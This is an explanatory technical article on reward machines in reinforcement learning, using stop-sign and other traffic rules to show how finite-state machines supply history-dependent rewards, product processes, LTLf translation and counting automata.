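# Reward machines for traffic rules and staged goals in reinforcement learning

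## Rewards, states and rules that depend on the past

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that determines a learning agent's reward from events in the environment. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, to express goals and rules that depend on what has already happened. One of the simplest such rules is that a car must stop at a stop sign before driving on.

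*Section 22450* of the California Vehicle Code (2024) requires a driver approaching a stop sign at an intersection to stop at the limit line, or before the near crosswalk if there is no limit line, or at the entrance to the intersecting road if there is neither. Suppose two cars approach the same limit line. Car A stops a metre short of it, which we assume is close enough to count as stopping at the line, and then pulls away at 2 m/s². Car B approaches at a steady 2 m/s (about 4.5 mph) without stopping, and at the line it accelerates exactly as car A does.

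| Time | Car A: position and speed | Car B: position and speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s before the line | 1 m short, 0 m/s | 2 m short, 2 m/s |
| 0.5 s before | 0.75 m short, 1 m/s | 1 m short, 2 m/s |
| At the line | 0 m, 2 m/s | 0 m, 2 m/s |
| 0.5 s after | 1.25 m past, 3 m/s | 1.25 m past, 3 m/s |

From the line onwards, the two cars have the same position and speed and take the same actions. They differ only in what they did in the second before the line, when car A obeyed the law and car B broke it.

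Real cars have behaved like car B. In January 2022 Tesla recalled up to 53,822 vehicles because, according to NHTSA (2022), the US road-safety regulator, the "rolling stop" feature of its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software could take them through an all-way stop without stopping first. The owners' letter, Tesla's *Important Safety Recall*, put the speed at up to 5.6 mph. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* lists the conditions for a rolling stop: the driver's profile had to have the feature switched on, the car had to be below that speed at an all-way stop, with good visibility, no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby, and limits of 30 mph or less on every road into the junction. Setting aside the switch, these are all facts about the present moment. None of them concerns whether the car has already stood still. (The feature was an option in a settings menu, so the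 recall is no evidence about badly written rewards. It does show that regulators take the difference between the two cars seriously.)

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The *agent* is the learner, here the program that drives the car. At each time step, the environment is in some *state*, for now the car's position and speed, and the agent picks an *action* (brake, coast or accelerate). The environment then moves to a next state, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent chooses its actions according to a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

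What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less. The *discount factor*, written γ and usually a little below 1, sets how much less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 to the return.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

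The *Q-function* gives the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following some policy. An agent that knew the Q-function of the best policy would only have to pick the action with the highest value. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates those values from experience. After every step it moves the old estimate part of the way towards a new target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

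$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. Suppose the car is stopped at the line and its current estimate for "accelerate" is 4. It accelerates, receives a reward of −1 (a small charge for time), and arrives in a state where its highest estimate for any action is 10. With γ = 0.9, the target is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. With α = 0.1, the new estimate is 4 + 0.1 × (8 − 4) = 4.4. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably, a table of such estimates converges to the values of an optimal policy.

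The update uses the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If the reward depends on something else, the table does not record it.

### Markovian reward and the two cars

A *Markovian reward* is a function r(s, a, s′) that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A *non-Markovian reward* also depends on earlier history.

At the moment of crossing, both cars are in the state (0 m, 2 m/s), both accelerate, and both arrive at (1.25 m, 3 m/s). A function returns one number for one input, so a Markovian reward over position and speed has to give both cars the same reward for the crossing. Any penalty for car B therefore applies to car A too. Adding more to the state, such as acceleration or a camera image, does not help if the cars also match on what is added. *Traffic Rule Compliant AVs using end-to-end RL*, an undated project page on self-driving, likewise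 concludes from this manoeuvre that a specification of correct behaviour has to store some of the car's past, because the car may pass the line only after it has stopped.

The designer could instead reward the stop itself, since "standing still just behind the line" is a fact about the present. Car A would then collect a reward that car B misses, but in the following example no size of reward makes a car stop and then drive on. Suppose driving off from a standstill is worth 8, and rolling on without stopping is worth 9 because it gets the car to its destination sooner. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for every step spent standing, waiting one more step before leaving is worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. That is more than 8, and it will be again at the next step, so the car never leaves. With a reward of 0.5, waiting is worth only 7.7, so a stationary car does leave. But a standstill is then worth no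 more than 8, and rolling on is worth 9, so the car never stops. No reward in between works either. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) makes the general point that a reward attached to a condition is given at every step at which the condition holds, and so encourages the agent to maintain it. To be given only the first time, the reward has to depend on whether the condition held before.

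Rewarding the car at the moment it comes to rest avoids the endless wait, but the car can then collect the reward repeatedly by stopping, creeping forward half a metre and stopping again. A designer who carefully chooses the size and exact place of the reward may still get lawful driving out of a Markovian reward. The example of the two cars therefore shows that a Markovian reward cannot attach the penalty to the offence itself, but it doesn't prove that every stop-sign task is beyond such rewards.

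*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers three ways to state a task and finds, for each, combinations of environment and task that no Markovian reward function can express. It also gives an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward function when one exists and reports when none does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) notes that the 2021 paper's negative results are only counterexamples, and identifies three later papers that give necessary and sufficient conditions for when a Markovian reward can express a given type of task.

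### Storing everything, or storing one flag

The obvious way to supply the missing history is to expand the state to include the full record of positions, speeds and actions so far. Any reward that depends on the past is then a function of the state.

Using the whole history as the state is correct but impractical. If the approach to the junction is divided into 20 positions and 5 speeds, there are 100 states. With three actions, the Q-table has 300 entries, and the car will revisit each of them many times. A ten-second approach in half-second steps has 20 decisions, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible histories from a single starting point, even if the road always responds to each action in the same way. Almost none of these histories will occur twice, so the agent learns almost nothing from one approach that it can use in the next. If the task has no fixed end, no finite table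 can hold every history. *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) points out that a designer likewise cannot list a reward for every history, because the number of possible histories is infinite.

The only fact in those 3.5 billion records that matters for the stop sign is whether the car has stopped at this line, and a yes-or-no flag can store it. Adding the flag to position and speed doubles the number of states from 100 to 200 and the Q-table from 300 entries to 600. At the crossing, car A is now in state (0 m, 2 m/s, has stopped) and car B is in (0 m, 2 m/s, has not stopped). Because the states differ, the rewards can differ, and the reward is Markovian again over the enlarged state. Brafman and colleagues give a similar example of a robot that should bring coffee only on request. If the state records whether a request has been made, the reward for bringing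 coffee can be determined without the rest of the history.

Both the reward and the agent's policy must depend on the flag. Suppose a car is 0.75 m before the line and moving at 1 m/s. It should accelerate if it has already made its stop and brake if it has not. A policy based only on position and speed would treat both cases the same way.

The designer still has to decide when the flag changes. It has to switch on when the car stops near the line, but presumably not when it stops four cars back in the queue. It has to switch off again after the crossing, or one stop would let the car run every later stop sign. Other rules need their own flags, and each yes-or-no flag doubles the number of states, so ten of them multiply it by 1,024 unless the designer notices which combinations cannot occur or do not matter. Bacchus and colleagues wrote that a good enlargement of the state generally takes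 "considerable cleverness", especially when the designer wants to keep it small.

The flag is already a finite-state machine, because it has two possible values, a starting value, and a rule for which events switch it from one to the other.

### Finite-state machines

A finite-state machine is always in exactly one of a fixed, finite number of states, and it moves between them in response to inputs. The usual example is a coin-operated subway turnstile, which has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push. Pushing a locked turnstile does nothing. A coin unlocks it, and the next push lets one passenger through and locks it again.

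The effect of a push depends on what came before, but the turnstile keeps no record of the day's passengers. It stores only its current state, locked or unlocked, so it can't count extra coins. A second coin dropped into an unlocked turnstile changes nothing, and a passenger who pays twice still gets through only once.

The stop-sign flag works like the turnstile, with "stands still at the line" replacing the coin and "crosses the line" replacing the push. A turnstile physically blocks a passenger who has not paid, but Car B can still cross without stopping, and the flag only makes it possible to penalize the crossing. If the machine itself outputs a number at every step, such as −10 for a crossing without a stop and 0 for a crossing after one, it becomes a small reward machine.

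Below, "machine state" means the state the reward machine is in, and "environment state" means the situation on the road.

### Where the idea came from

The idea grew out of planning research. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove wanted to reward behaviour that extends over time, such as responding to a request within a set number of steps. They wrote the rewards as formulas in a temporal logic, which adds operators such as "previously", "once" and "since" to ordinary logic. The formula for the lawful crossing is roughly "the car is crossing now, and it has not crossed since it last stood at the line". Their algorithm turned such formulas into an ordinary MDP by adding to each state only the history the formulas required, which automated the hand-made flag. In 2006, Sylvie Thiébaux and colleagues followed with a logic that looks forward in time. Brafman and colleagues then used a richer logic and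 compiled each formula into a finite-state machine, with a guarantee that the enlarged MDP is as small as possible. In the worst case the machine's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though most machines are manageable. Learning researchers were meanwhile doing something similar. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) describe the popular method, which is to translate the formula into a machine, reward the agent when the machine reaches an accepting state (one that marks the formula as satisfied), and learn over environment state and machine state together. Toro Icarte, Klassen, Richard Valenzano and Sheila McIlraith (2018) introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, where the designer writes the machine directly. The machine could give different rewards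 at different stages, whereas the earlier method rewarded the agent for satisfying a formula. They also saw no reason to hide the machine from the learner, since somebody has to program the reward function anyway. In their coffee delivery example, the machine has one state for fetching the coffee and another for taking it to the office, so an agent that can read the machine has this two-stage structure available from the start.

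## What a reward machine is

A two-valued flag becomes a reward machine once somebody specifies what it reads at each step and what reward it outputs. Toro Icarte and colleagues tidied up their original definition in a journal paper of 2022. In that version, a reward machine consists of:

- *U*, a finite set of machine states
- *u*₀, the machine state in which every episode (one run of the task from start to finish) begins
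- *F*, a finite set of terminal states, separate from *U*, which end the episode
- δ<sub>u</sub>, the transition function, which takes the present machine state and a label and returns the next machine state
- δ<sub>r</sub>, the reward output, which comes in a simple and a general version

A *proposition* is a yes-or-no statement about the present step, such as "the car is standing still", and a *label* is the set of propositions that are true at that step. If 𝒫 is the set of propositions, then the set of all possible labels is 2<sup>𝒫</sup>, and the transition function has the form

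$$\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F$$

Four propositions give 2⁴ = 16 labels, from the empty label to the one that contains all four. *F* can be empty, for a task that never ends.

The machine has no direct access to the road. Its labels come from a *labelling function* L, which takes the environment state before the step, the action, and the environment state after the step:

$$L : S \times A \times S \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$$

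L may be a trained detector or an arithmetic test. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses an arithmetic test for a simple highway simulator. The agent observes the position and speed of its own car and of the four closest vehicles in front. The proposition "car *i* is in front and too close" is true when both position coordinates of car *i* are below 0.1.

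In a *simple reward machine*, the reward output takes the machine state and the label and returns a number:

$$\delta_r : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$$

A diagram of a reward machine has a circle for each machine state and an arrow, or edge, for each transition. Each edge has a reward and a condition on the label.

### A machine for the stop sign

Four propositions are enough for one junction:

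- **approach**: the front of the car is in the last metre before the line (both ends included)
- **still**: the car's speed is zero
- **crossed**: the front of the car passed the line during this step
- **destination**: the car has reached its destination, a point 15 m beyond the line

The environment state after the step determines whether "approach", "still" and "destination" are true. "Crossed" also depends on where the car was before the step, so L needs both environment states.

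The machine has three ordinary states and two terminal ones, "violation" and "arrived". It starts in "not yet stopped".

| Machine state | Condition on the label | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet stopped | crossed | Violation (end) | −10 |
| Not yet stopped | approach and still, not crossed | Stopped | 0 |
| Not yet stopped | anything else | Not yet stopped | 0 |
| Stopped | crossed | Crossed legally | 0 |
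| Stopped | anything else | Stopped | 0 |
| Crossed legally | destination | Arrived (end) | +10 |
| Crossed legally | anything else | Crossed legally | 0 |

The transition function has to cover every combination of machine state and label, or 3 × 16 = 48 cases. Seven rows are enough because most of the propositions are irrelevant in any given machine state.

Stopping earns no reward in itself, so the car has no reason to wait at the line forever or stop repeatedly. The +10 comes only at the destination, and with γ = 0.9 each extra step of waiting cuts its present value by a tenth. A car that never crosses gets 0 and one that crosses without stopping gets a negative return, so the best policy is to stop, cross and drive on.

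In *Lecture 2* of a course that covers reward machines, Alechina and Logan use the term "task completion reward machine" for a machine that gives a non-zero reward only on entering a terminal state. The reward is positive if the task is complete and negative if the agent has broken a rule. In their example, a robot must bring both coffee and mail to an office without stepping on any decorations. Picking up the coffee first leads to one machine state and picking up the mail first leads to another, but the second pick-up leads to the same state either way. The machine does not store the order after that, because it no longer matters.

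Alechina and Logan set the reward for stepping on a decoration to −∞. That would be awkward at the stop sign. If the road is icy and every action carries some small chance of sliding over the line, every action has an expected return of −∞, and the agent has no way to prefer careful braking to driving straight through. With a finite penalty, the expected return still depends on how likely each action is to cross the line.

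The table also has a loophole. If a car stops at the line, backs up ten metres and then drives through at full speed, the crossing still counts as legal, because no edge leads from "stopped" back to "not yet stopped". A designer can close the loophole by adding that edge for any label that contains neither "approach" nor "crossed".

Work on formalising traffic law had already produced state machines for stop signs. In *Towards a Digital Highway Code*, Alves and Schwammberger (2022) modelled rule 171 of the UK Highway Code as a timed automaton, which is a finite-state machine with clocks. The rule requires drivers to stop behind the line and then wait for a safe gap in the traffic. Their automaton has no rewards and describes only how a car may properly enter the junction, whereas a reward machine also needs an edge for a car that enters improperly. But it does include the safe gap, which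 the table above omits, so under the table car A could stop, pull out in front of a lorry and still cross "legally". A designer could fix this by adding a fifth proposition, "safe gap", and sending the machine from "stopped" to "violation" if the car crosses without one. This requires no new machine state, because whether there is a gap depends only on the current traffic.

### The two cars, step by step

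Cars A and B reach the line at the same speed and accelerate in the same way, but only car A has stopped. The trace starts 1.5 seconds before they reach the line and advances in half-second steps. At the start, car A is 1.25 m short of the line and braking from 1 m/s, while car B is 3 m short and moving at a steady 2 m/s.

| Step ends | Car A: label | Car A: machine state after the step | Reward | Car B: label | Car B: machine state after the step | Reward |
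|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s before the line | approach, still | Stopped | 0 | (empty) | Not yet stopped | 0 |
| 0.5 s before | approach | Stopped | 0 | approach | Not yet stopped | 0 |
| At the line | approach | Stopped | 0 | approach | Not yet stopped | 0 |
| 0.5 s after | crossed | Crossed legally | 0 | crossed | Violation | −10 |
| 3 s after | destination | Arrived | +10 | | | |

(Car A's labels are empty in the four steps between the last two rows, and its rewards are 0.)

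In the fourth step, both cars go from (0 m, 2 m/s) to (1.25 m, 3 m/s) with the same action, and both produce the label {crossed}. Car A gets a reward of 0 and car B gets −10, only because the machine was in a different state for each car when the step began. With γ = 0.9, the return from the first row is 10 × 0.9⁸ = 4.30 for car A and −10 × 0.9³ = −7.29 for car B.

Changing the labelling function can change which cars earn the reward, even if every row of the transition table stays the same. Suppose the function counted any speed up to 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s), the top speed of Tesla's rolling stop, as "still". Car B, at 2 m/s, would be "still" when it entered the last metre. The machine would move to "stopped", and car B would cross legally and collect its +10 at the destination.

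### General machines

In the general version of a reward machine, δ<sub>r</sub> takes only the machine state, and it returns a whole reward function instead of a number:

$$\delta_r : U \to [\,S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}\,]$$

While the machine is in state *u*, the agent's reward for a step from *s* to *s′* with action *a* is δ<sub>r</sub>(*u*)(*s*, *a*, *s′*).

Any simple machine can take this form. For the stop sign, the reward function for "not yet stopped" returns −10 if the step's label contains "crossed" and 0 otherwise. The function for "stopped" always returns 0, and the function for "crossed legally" returns 10 for a step that ends at the destination and 0 for any other.

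The reverse does not hold, because a simple machine has only finitely many rewards, at most one for each combination of machine state and label. Toro Icarte and colleagues needed the general version for a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints. The robot received a reward of 1,000 for every lap between two points and a small penalty at each step that grew with the square of the forces it applied to its joints. Those forces vary continuously, so a finite set of rewards cannot cover all the possible penalties. A driving task would need a general machine for the same reason if the designer wanted to penalize the car in proportion to how harshly it accelerated.

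(In automata theory, a machine whose output belongs to its transitions is a Mealy machine, and one whose output belongs to its states is a Moore machine. Apart from the terminal states, simple reward machines are Mealy machines and general ones are Moore machines. The 2018 definition put a reward function on every edge. The 2022 definition can express the same rewards with fewer functions.)

In both versions, the reward depends on the machine state *before* the update, which is easy to get wrong in code. If a programmer updated the machine first and then looked up the reward, car B's crossing would count as a step taken in "violation". That state is terminal and gives no reward, so the agent would never receive the −10.

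### The product process

The agent now faces two things that change at every step, the environment state *s* and the machine state *u*. The *product process* treats the pair ⟨*s*, *u*⟩ as a single state. Its transition probabilities are

$$p'(\langle s',u'\rangle \mid \langle s,u\rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

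The reward for a step is still δ<sub>r</sub>(*u*)(*s*, *a*, *s′*) for as long as *u* is not terminal. After that, the reward is zero.

The machine adds no randomness. The car's next position has the same probabilities as before, and the transition function then determines the next machine state. The reward depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair, so it is Markovian over pairs even though it isn't Markovian over environment states. Toro Icarte and colleagues conclude that the product process is an ordinary MDP, and that any policy has the same expected return in it as in the original task with the machine attached.

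*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) credits the idea to Bacchus and colleagues and illustrates it with a small example. The environment has two states, one in which a proposition *p* is false and one in which it is true. From the first, one action leads to the second with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.5. From the second, the agent can stay or go back. It gets a reward only the first time *p* becomes true. The paper's equivalent MDP has two copies of each state, and only one of the four, "*p* is true for the first time", carries the reward.

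A simple reward machine for the same task has two machine states, "not yet" and "already", with the reward on the edge between them. That also makes four pairs, but an agent that starts with *p* false can only ever reach three of them. The machine moves to "already" in the very step in which *p* becomes true, so "*p* is true, not yet" never occurs. (Toro Icarte and colleagues note that putting rewards on edges sometimes saves states in this way.)

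A designer with several rules can run several machines side by side. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) takes the product of the environment with several automata and proves that the result is equivalent to the original problem. As with flags, the numbers of states multiply, so three machines with three states each give up to 27 combinations for each environment state.

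The product process is an MDP, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can run on it, and an algorithm that finds the best policy in ordinary MDPs will also find it here. For Q-learning, the only change is that the table has an entry for each combination of environment state, machine state and action. There are faster methods that also use the machine's structure.

As with the flag, the policy has to take the machine state as an input. If the machine issued the rewards but the agent's table covered only environment states, accelerating at the line at 2 m/s would have a single entry. The return would be −10 if the car had not stopped, and 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90 if it had and arrived five steps after the crossing step. With equally many visits of each kind, the estimate would stay around −2.05, which is far too low for car A and too high for car B, and more training would not help. The product process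 has a separate entry for each case.

After training, an engineer can discard an ordinary reward function, but with a reward machine they can discard only the rewards. The labelling and transition functions have to keep running in the car because together they produce one of the policy's inputs.

### Does the memory do any work?

A designer can draw a machine with several states that stores nothing useful. To find out, take each label in turn and see whether the next machine state depends on the present one. If it never does, there is some function *f* such that

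$$\delta_u(u,\sigma) = f(\sigma) \quad \text{for every machine state } u \text{ and label } \sigma$$

Each new label then replaces what the machine had stored. If the labels also depend only on the environment state the car has reached, the machine is a Markovian reward written as a list of cases.

The stop-sign machine passes the test because the label {crossed} leads to "violation" from one state and to "crossed legally" from another. The label {approach} leaves the machine in whichever state it was in, "not yet stopped" or "stopped".

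The machine that Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, designed for motorway driving does not pass it. It has four states:

| Machine state | The car is | Safe distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeping its lane | kept to the vehicle in front | speed ÷ desired speed |
| 2 | keeping its lane | not kept to the vehicle in front | 0 |
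| 3 | changing lanes | kept to all four surrounding vehicles | speed ÷ desired speed |
| 4 | changing lanes | not kept to at least one of the four | 0 |

Yan and colleagues define each machine state by a formula over present conditions, namely the car's sideways position relative to its target lane and the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it. The machine's previous state makes no difference. The target lane depends on the agent's latest action, but it is also among the 29 numbers that the agent receives as a description of the driving situation. The whole machine therefore reduces to a Markovian reward, which is speed divided by desired speed if the relevant distances are safe and zero otherwise.

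Yan and colleagues introduce reward machines as a way to express tasks that depend on history, but their own machine doesn't use history. It may still be a good reward. The agent also observes the machine's state, which summarizes several distance checks, and this could well help it learn. If their car drives more safely than others, though, memory in the reward machine can't be the reason.

The condition about labels is needed because the reward depends on the machine state before the update, which reflects the previous step's label. Suppose a machine stores only whether the last label contained "still". That label describes the state the car had reached by the end of the previous step, which is also the state in which the present step begins. The car's current speed therefore shows whether the label contained "still", and the reward is Markovian. If the machine instead stores whether the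 last label contained "the driver braked during this step", the reward depends on the previous action, which the car's position and speed do not record. This machine therefore does use history, but only from one step back.

Merely having a reward machine thus says little about a system. As Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, a machine with a single state can express every Markovian reward function: the designer makes that function the output of the one state, and the machine stays there forever. The number of states is no guide either, since the motorway machine has four and no memory, while the turnstile has two and needs both. (There are also rewards that depend on history in ways no finite number of machine states can capture.)

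Labels can also hold memory of earlier steps. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* uses formulas that cover a stretch of time as conditions in its reward machine. One of them, for "lazy" driving, requires that the car is never fast during a ten-step window. Under the 2022 definition, a labelling function receives only the state before a single step, the action, and the state after it, so it could not evaluate such a formula unless the environment state already contained the recent past. With such labels, a machine could fail the test and still reward the agent for what it did ten steps ago.

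## Writing traffic rules and staged goals as reward machines

The stop-sign machine expresses a sequence, "stop, then go". The table below gives machine fragments for four other kinds of rule. It assumes that no two of the listed events happen in the same step. Any label not listed leaves the machine in its current state and gives a reward of 0.

| Rule | Machine state | Condition on the label | Next machine state | Reward |
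|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cross a solid line | Driving | crosses a solid line | Driving | −10 |
| Yield unless on a priority road | Ordinary road | passes a priority sign | Priority road | 0 |
| | Ordinary road | cuts in front of crossing traffic | Ordinary road | −10 |
| | Priority road | passes an end-of-priority sign | Ordinary road | 0 |
| Change lanes, then take the off-ramp | Lane change due | in the adjacent lane | Exit due | +2 |
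| | Exit due | on the off-ramp | Exited (end) | +10 |
| | Either of these | past the exit | Missed (end) | 0 |
| Repeat a route between A and B | Heading for A | at A | Heading for B | 0 |
| | Heading for B | at B | Heading for A | +10 |

The solid-line rule needs only one machine state because its penalty is Markovian, depending only on whether the car is crossing a line at the current step. A second state is useful only if the offence has later consequences, for example if a car that has crossed the line loses its reward for arriving.

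Priority rules, by contrast, can depend on a sign the car passed long before the junction. In much of Europe, a yellow diamond sign gives a road priority until another sign ends it, so the machine has to store which sign came last. But if the agent's observations include a map that marks priority roads, the environment state already contains this information, and one machine state is enough again.

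The machine's two stages matter because they let it give the +2 bonus only once, so the car gains nothing by weaving in and out of the adjacent lane. If the only reward were the +10 at the end, the stages would not affect the car's reward, since it can only reach the off-ramp through the adjacent lane. *Continuous-Time Reward Machines* (Falah, Guha and Trivedi, 2025) describes a driving task in which the stages matter even without such a bonus. A vehicle has to fetch medical supplies from a depot and deliver them to a hospital, and the correct turn at a given junction depends on whether it has the supplies yet.

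The repeated route has no terminal state. A bus that parks at B collects nothing more until it has been back to A.

The English wording of a rule is a poor guide to whether it needs memory. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) uses a Minecraft-like game in which one rule is "If it's night time, stay in the shed until daylight." The paper's formula for this rule requires only that the agent be in the shed at every step when it is night, although the English version sounds like a rule about history.

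### From a formula to a machine

A designer does not have to draw the machine by hand. Linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, is a language for statements about a sequence of labels that comes to an end, such as one episode of driving. It adds these operators to the "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) of ordinary logic:

- **next** φ: there is another step, and φ holds there
- **weak next** φ: if there is another step, φ holds there
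- **eventually** φ: φ holds now or at some later step
- **always** φ: φ holds now and at every later step
- φ **until** ψ: ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that

Let "stop" be short for "approach and still, not crossed", the condition that moves the stop-sign machine to "stopped". The legal rule is then

$$(\neg\text{crossed}\ \mathbf{until}\ \text{stop})\ \vee\ \mathbf{always}\ \neg\text{crossed}$$

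The second half is there because the law doesn't oblige anybody to drive up to the junction. But a car that never leaves its garage satisfies this formula perfectly, so it is no use as a task on its own. The full task is to stop, cross and arrive:

$$(\neg\text{crossed}\ \mathbf{until}\ \text{stop})\ \wedge\ \mathbf{eventually}\,(\text{crossed} \wedge \mathbf{next}\ \mathbf{eventually}\ \text{destination})$$

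One way to turn this into an automaton is to work out, after each label, what the rest of the episode must still satisfy. Each distinct remaining requirement becomes a state.

| Still to satisfy | Label contains | Still to satisfy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The whole formula | crossed | Impossible to satisfy |
| The whole formula | stop | **eventually** (crossed ∧ **next eventually** destination) |
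| **eventually** (crossed ∧ **next eventually** destination) | crossed | **eventually** destination |
| **eventually** destination | destination | Nothing |

Any other label leaves the requirement unchanged. There are five requirements, counting "impossible" and "nothing", one for each state of the stop-sign machine. "Impossible" and "nothing" are the two terminal states, and "nothing" is the accepting one. Software can do such translations automatically, and Alechina and Logan list several tools, including Spot and LTLf2DFA.

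The automaton only accepts or rejects, so the last step is to add rewards. For a single formula, Alechina and Logan use a task completion machine, which gives a reward of 1 for entering the accepting state. Camacho and colleagues allow a list of formulas, each with its own reward, and give that reward at every step at which the history so far satisfies the formula. Their construction runs one automaton per formula side by side and, at each step, adds up the rewards of those that are in an accepting state after reading the label. They prove that the resulting machine gives the same rewards as the list. Its number of states can be the product of the automata's state counts, as with reward machines run side by side, but often fewer states are enough. For example, "The car is crossing a solid line now" takes a two-state automaton, but a reward machine can put the penalty on an edge and needs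 no extra state, as the first table shows.

Once the car has arrived, its history satisfies the formula forever, so rewarding it at every step would give it +10 at each further step unless the episode ended on arrival. Camacho and colleagues guard against this in a coffee-delivery task by adding a clause to the formula: once the agent has fetched the coffee, it may be at the office only at the final step.

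### What an optimal policy guarantees

Alechina and Logan state without proof that any optimal policy for such a machine satisfies the LTLf formula if the formula can be satisfied. This holds in a deterministic environment because a policy that satisfies the formula earns a positive return and any other policy earns zero or less.

In a random environment, discounting can break the guarantee. Suppose a car on an icy road can choose between two plans, with the stop-sign machine's rewards of +10 and −10 and γ = 0.9. The careful plan always stops lawfully and earns its reward after 12 steps. The hasty plan earns its reward after 6 steps, but with probability 0.05 the car slides over the line at step 4.

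| Plan | Expected return, γ = 0.9 | Expected return, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 × 0.9¹² = 2.82 | 10 |
| Hasty | 0.95 × 10 × 0.9⁶ − 0.05 × 10 × 0.9⁴ = 4.72 | 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 |

With discounting, the optimal policy runs the stop sign one time in twenty, even though another available policy never runs it. A penalty of −∞ would rule out the hasty plan here. If the unlucky 5% of cars instead got stuck in a snowdrift before the line, the penalty would not help, because those cars would break no rule and earn 0, leaving the hasty plan with a return of 5.05.

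The clean case is γ = 1, with a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula and 0 for everything else. The expected return is then exactly the probability of satisfying the formula, and an optimal policy makes that probability as high as it can be. If the best possible figure on the icy road is 97%, the optimal policy fails 3% of the time. (Adding a penalty of 1 for violations changes the objective to the probability of success minus the probability of violation. A car that is more likely to slide than to arrive would then do best to stay parked.)

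Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, likewise aim to maximize the probability of satisfying the specification in random environments. In their system the maximum expected return is 1, and any policy that reaches it satisfies the specification with probability 1.

All of these results concern an optimal policy, which the agent still has to find. Camacho and colleagues point out that deep Q-learning, unlike tabular Q-learning, is not guaranteed to find one and can even diverge. The results also assume that the labels and the formula are correct, so if either is wrong, an optimal policy can still break the law.

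### Counting

Reward machines can distinguish histories only in the ways that regular expressions can. A regular expression is a pattern built from sequence, choice and repetition, such as "any number of laps, then a stop at the depot". LTLf can express slightly less. Suppose a bus should have its brakes checked after every second lap. A machine with two states, "odd" and "even", can track this, but no LTLf formula can express it. Linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which Brafman and colleagues used, can express everything a finite automaton can recognise, though Camacho and colleagues find its syntax less intuitive.

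A finite machine cannot count without an upper limit. In *Counting Reward Automata*, Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a grid on which an agent has to visit a letter A some number of times, then B, and then C exactly as often as it visited A. A reward machine would need a separate state for each possible number of As, and so infinitely many states. Their *counting reward automaton* adds counters that the machine can raise, lower and compare with zero. For this task it has two non-terminal states and one counter. The counter goes up with every A and, after the B, down with every C, and the agent gets its reward when the counter reaches zero. With two counters, such an automaton can compute anything a Turing machine can, and therefore anything an ordinary computer program can.

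Bester and colleagues also overstate the limits of existing finite-state methods when they write that these cannot solve any problem that involves counting visits to a state. Reward machines can solve such problems when the count has a fixed maximum, and the paper's own comparison includes machines built this way. In one office task, an agent collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each addressee and delivers everything. The counting automaton has three non-terminal states however much mail there is. The reward machine also works, but it needs a separate state for every combination of stage and count, which makes it tedious to write and hard to check.

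Traffic rules rarely need more than a small count. At a four-way stop with one lane per road, at most three other cars can be waiting when a driver arrives, so four machine states are enough to record how many still have to go first. Counters save the designer from writing out a separate machine state for each count, but they do not by themselves make the learning problem smaller. The agent still has to learn over every combination of environment state, machine state and counter value, which is as many cases as without counters.

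### Speeds, distances and durations

A reward machine takes only yes-or-no propositions as input, so each speed or distance has to be compared with a threshold, like the 0.1 that marks a car as "too close" in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*. The machine cannot distinguish between values on the same side of the threshold. If a stop must be within 1 m of the line, stopping 0.9 m before it is as good as stopping 0.1 m before it, and stopping 1.1 m before it does not count.

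A reward machine can encode a duration as a chain of states. If each step takes half a second, a rule that a car must stand still for 3 seconds requires six consecutive steps labeled "still", and the machine can use one state for each step counted so far. At ten steps per second, the chain must count 30 steps. This method requires steps of equal length because it measures time by counting them.

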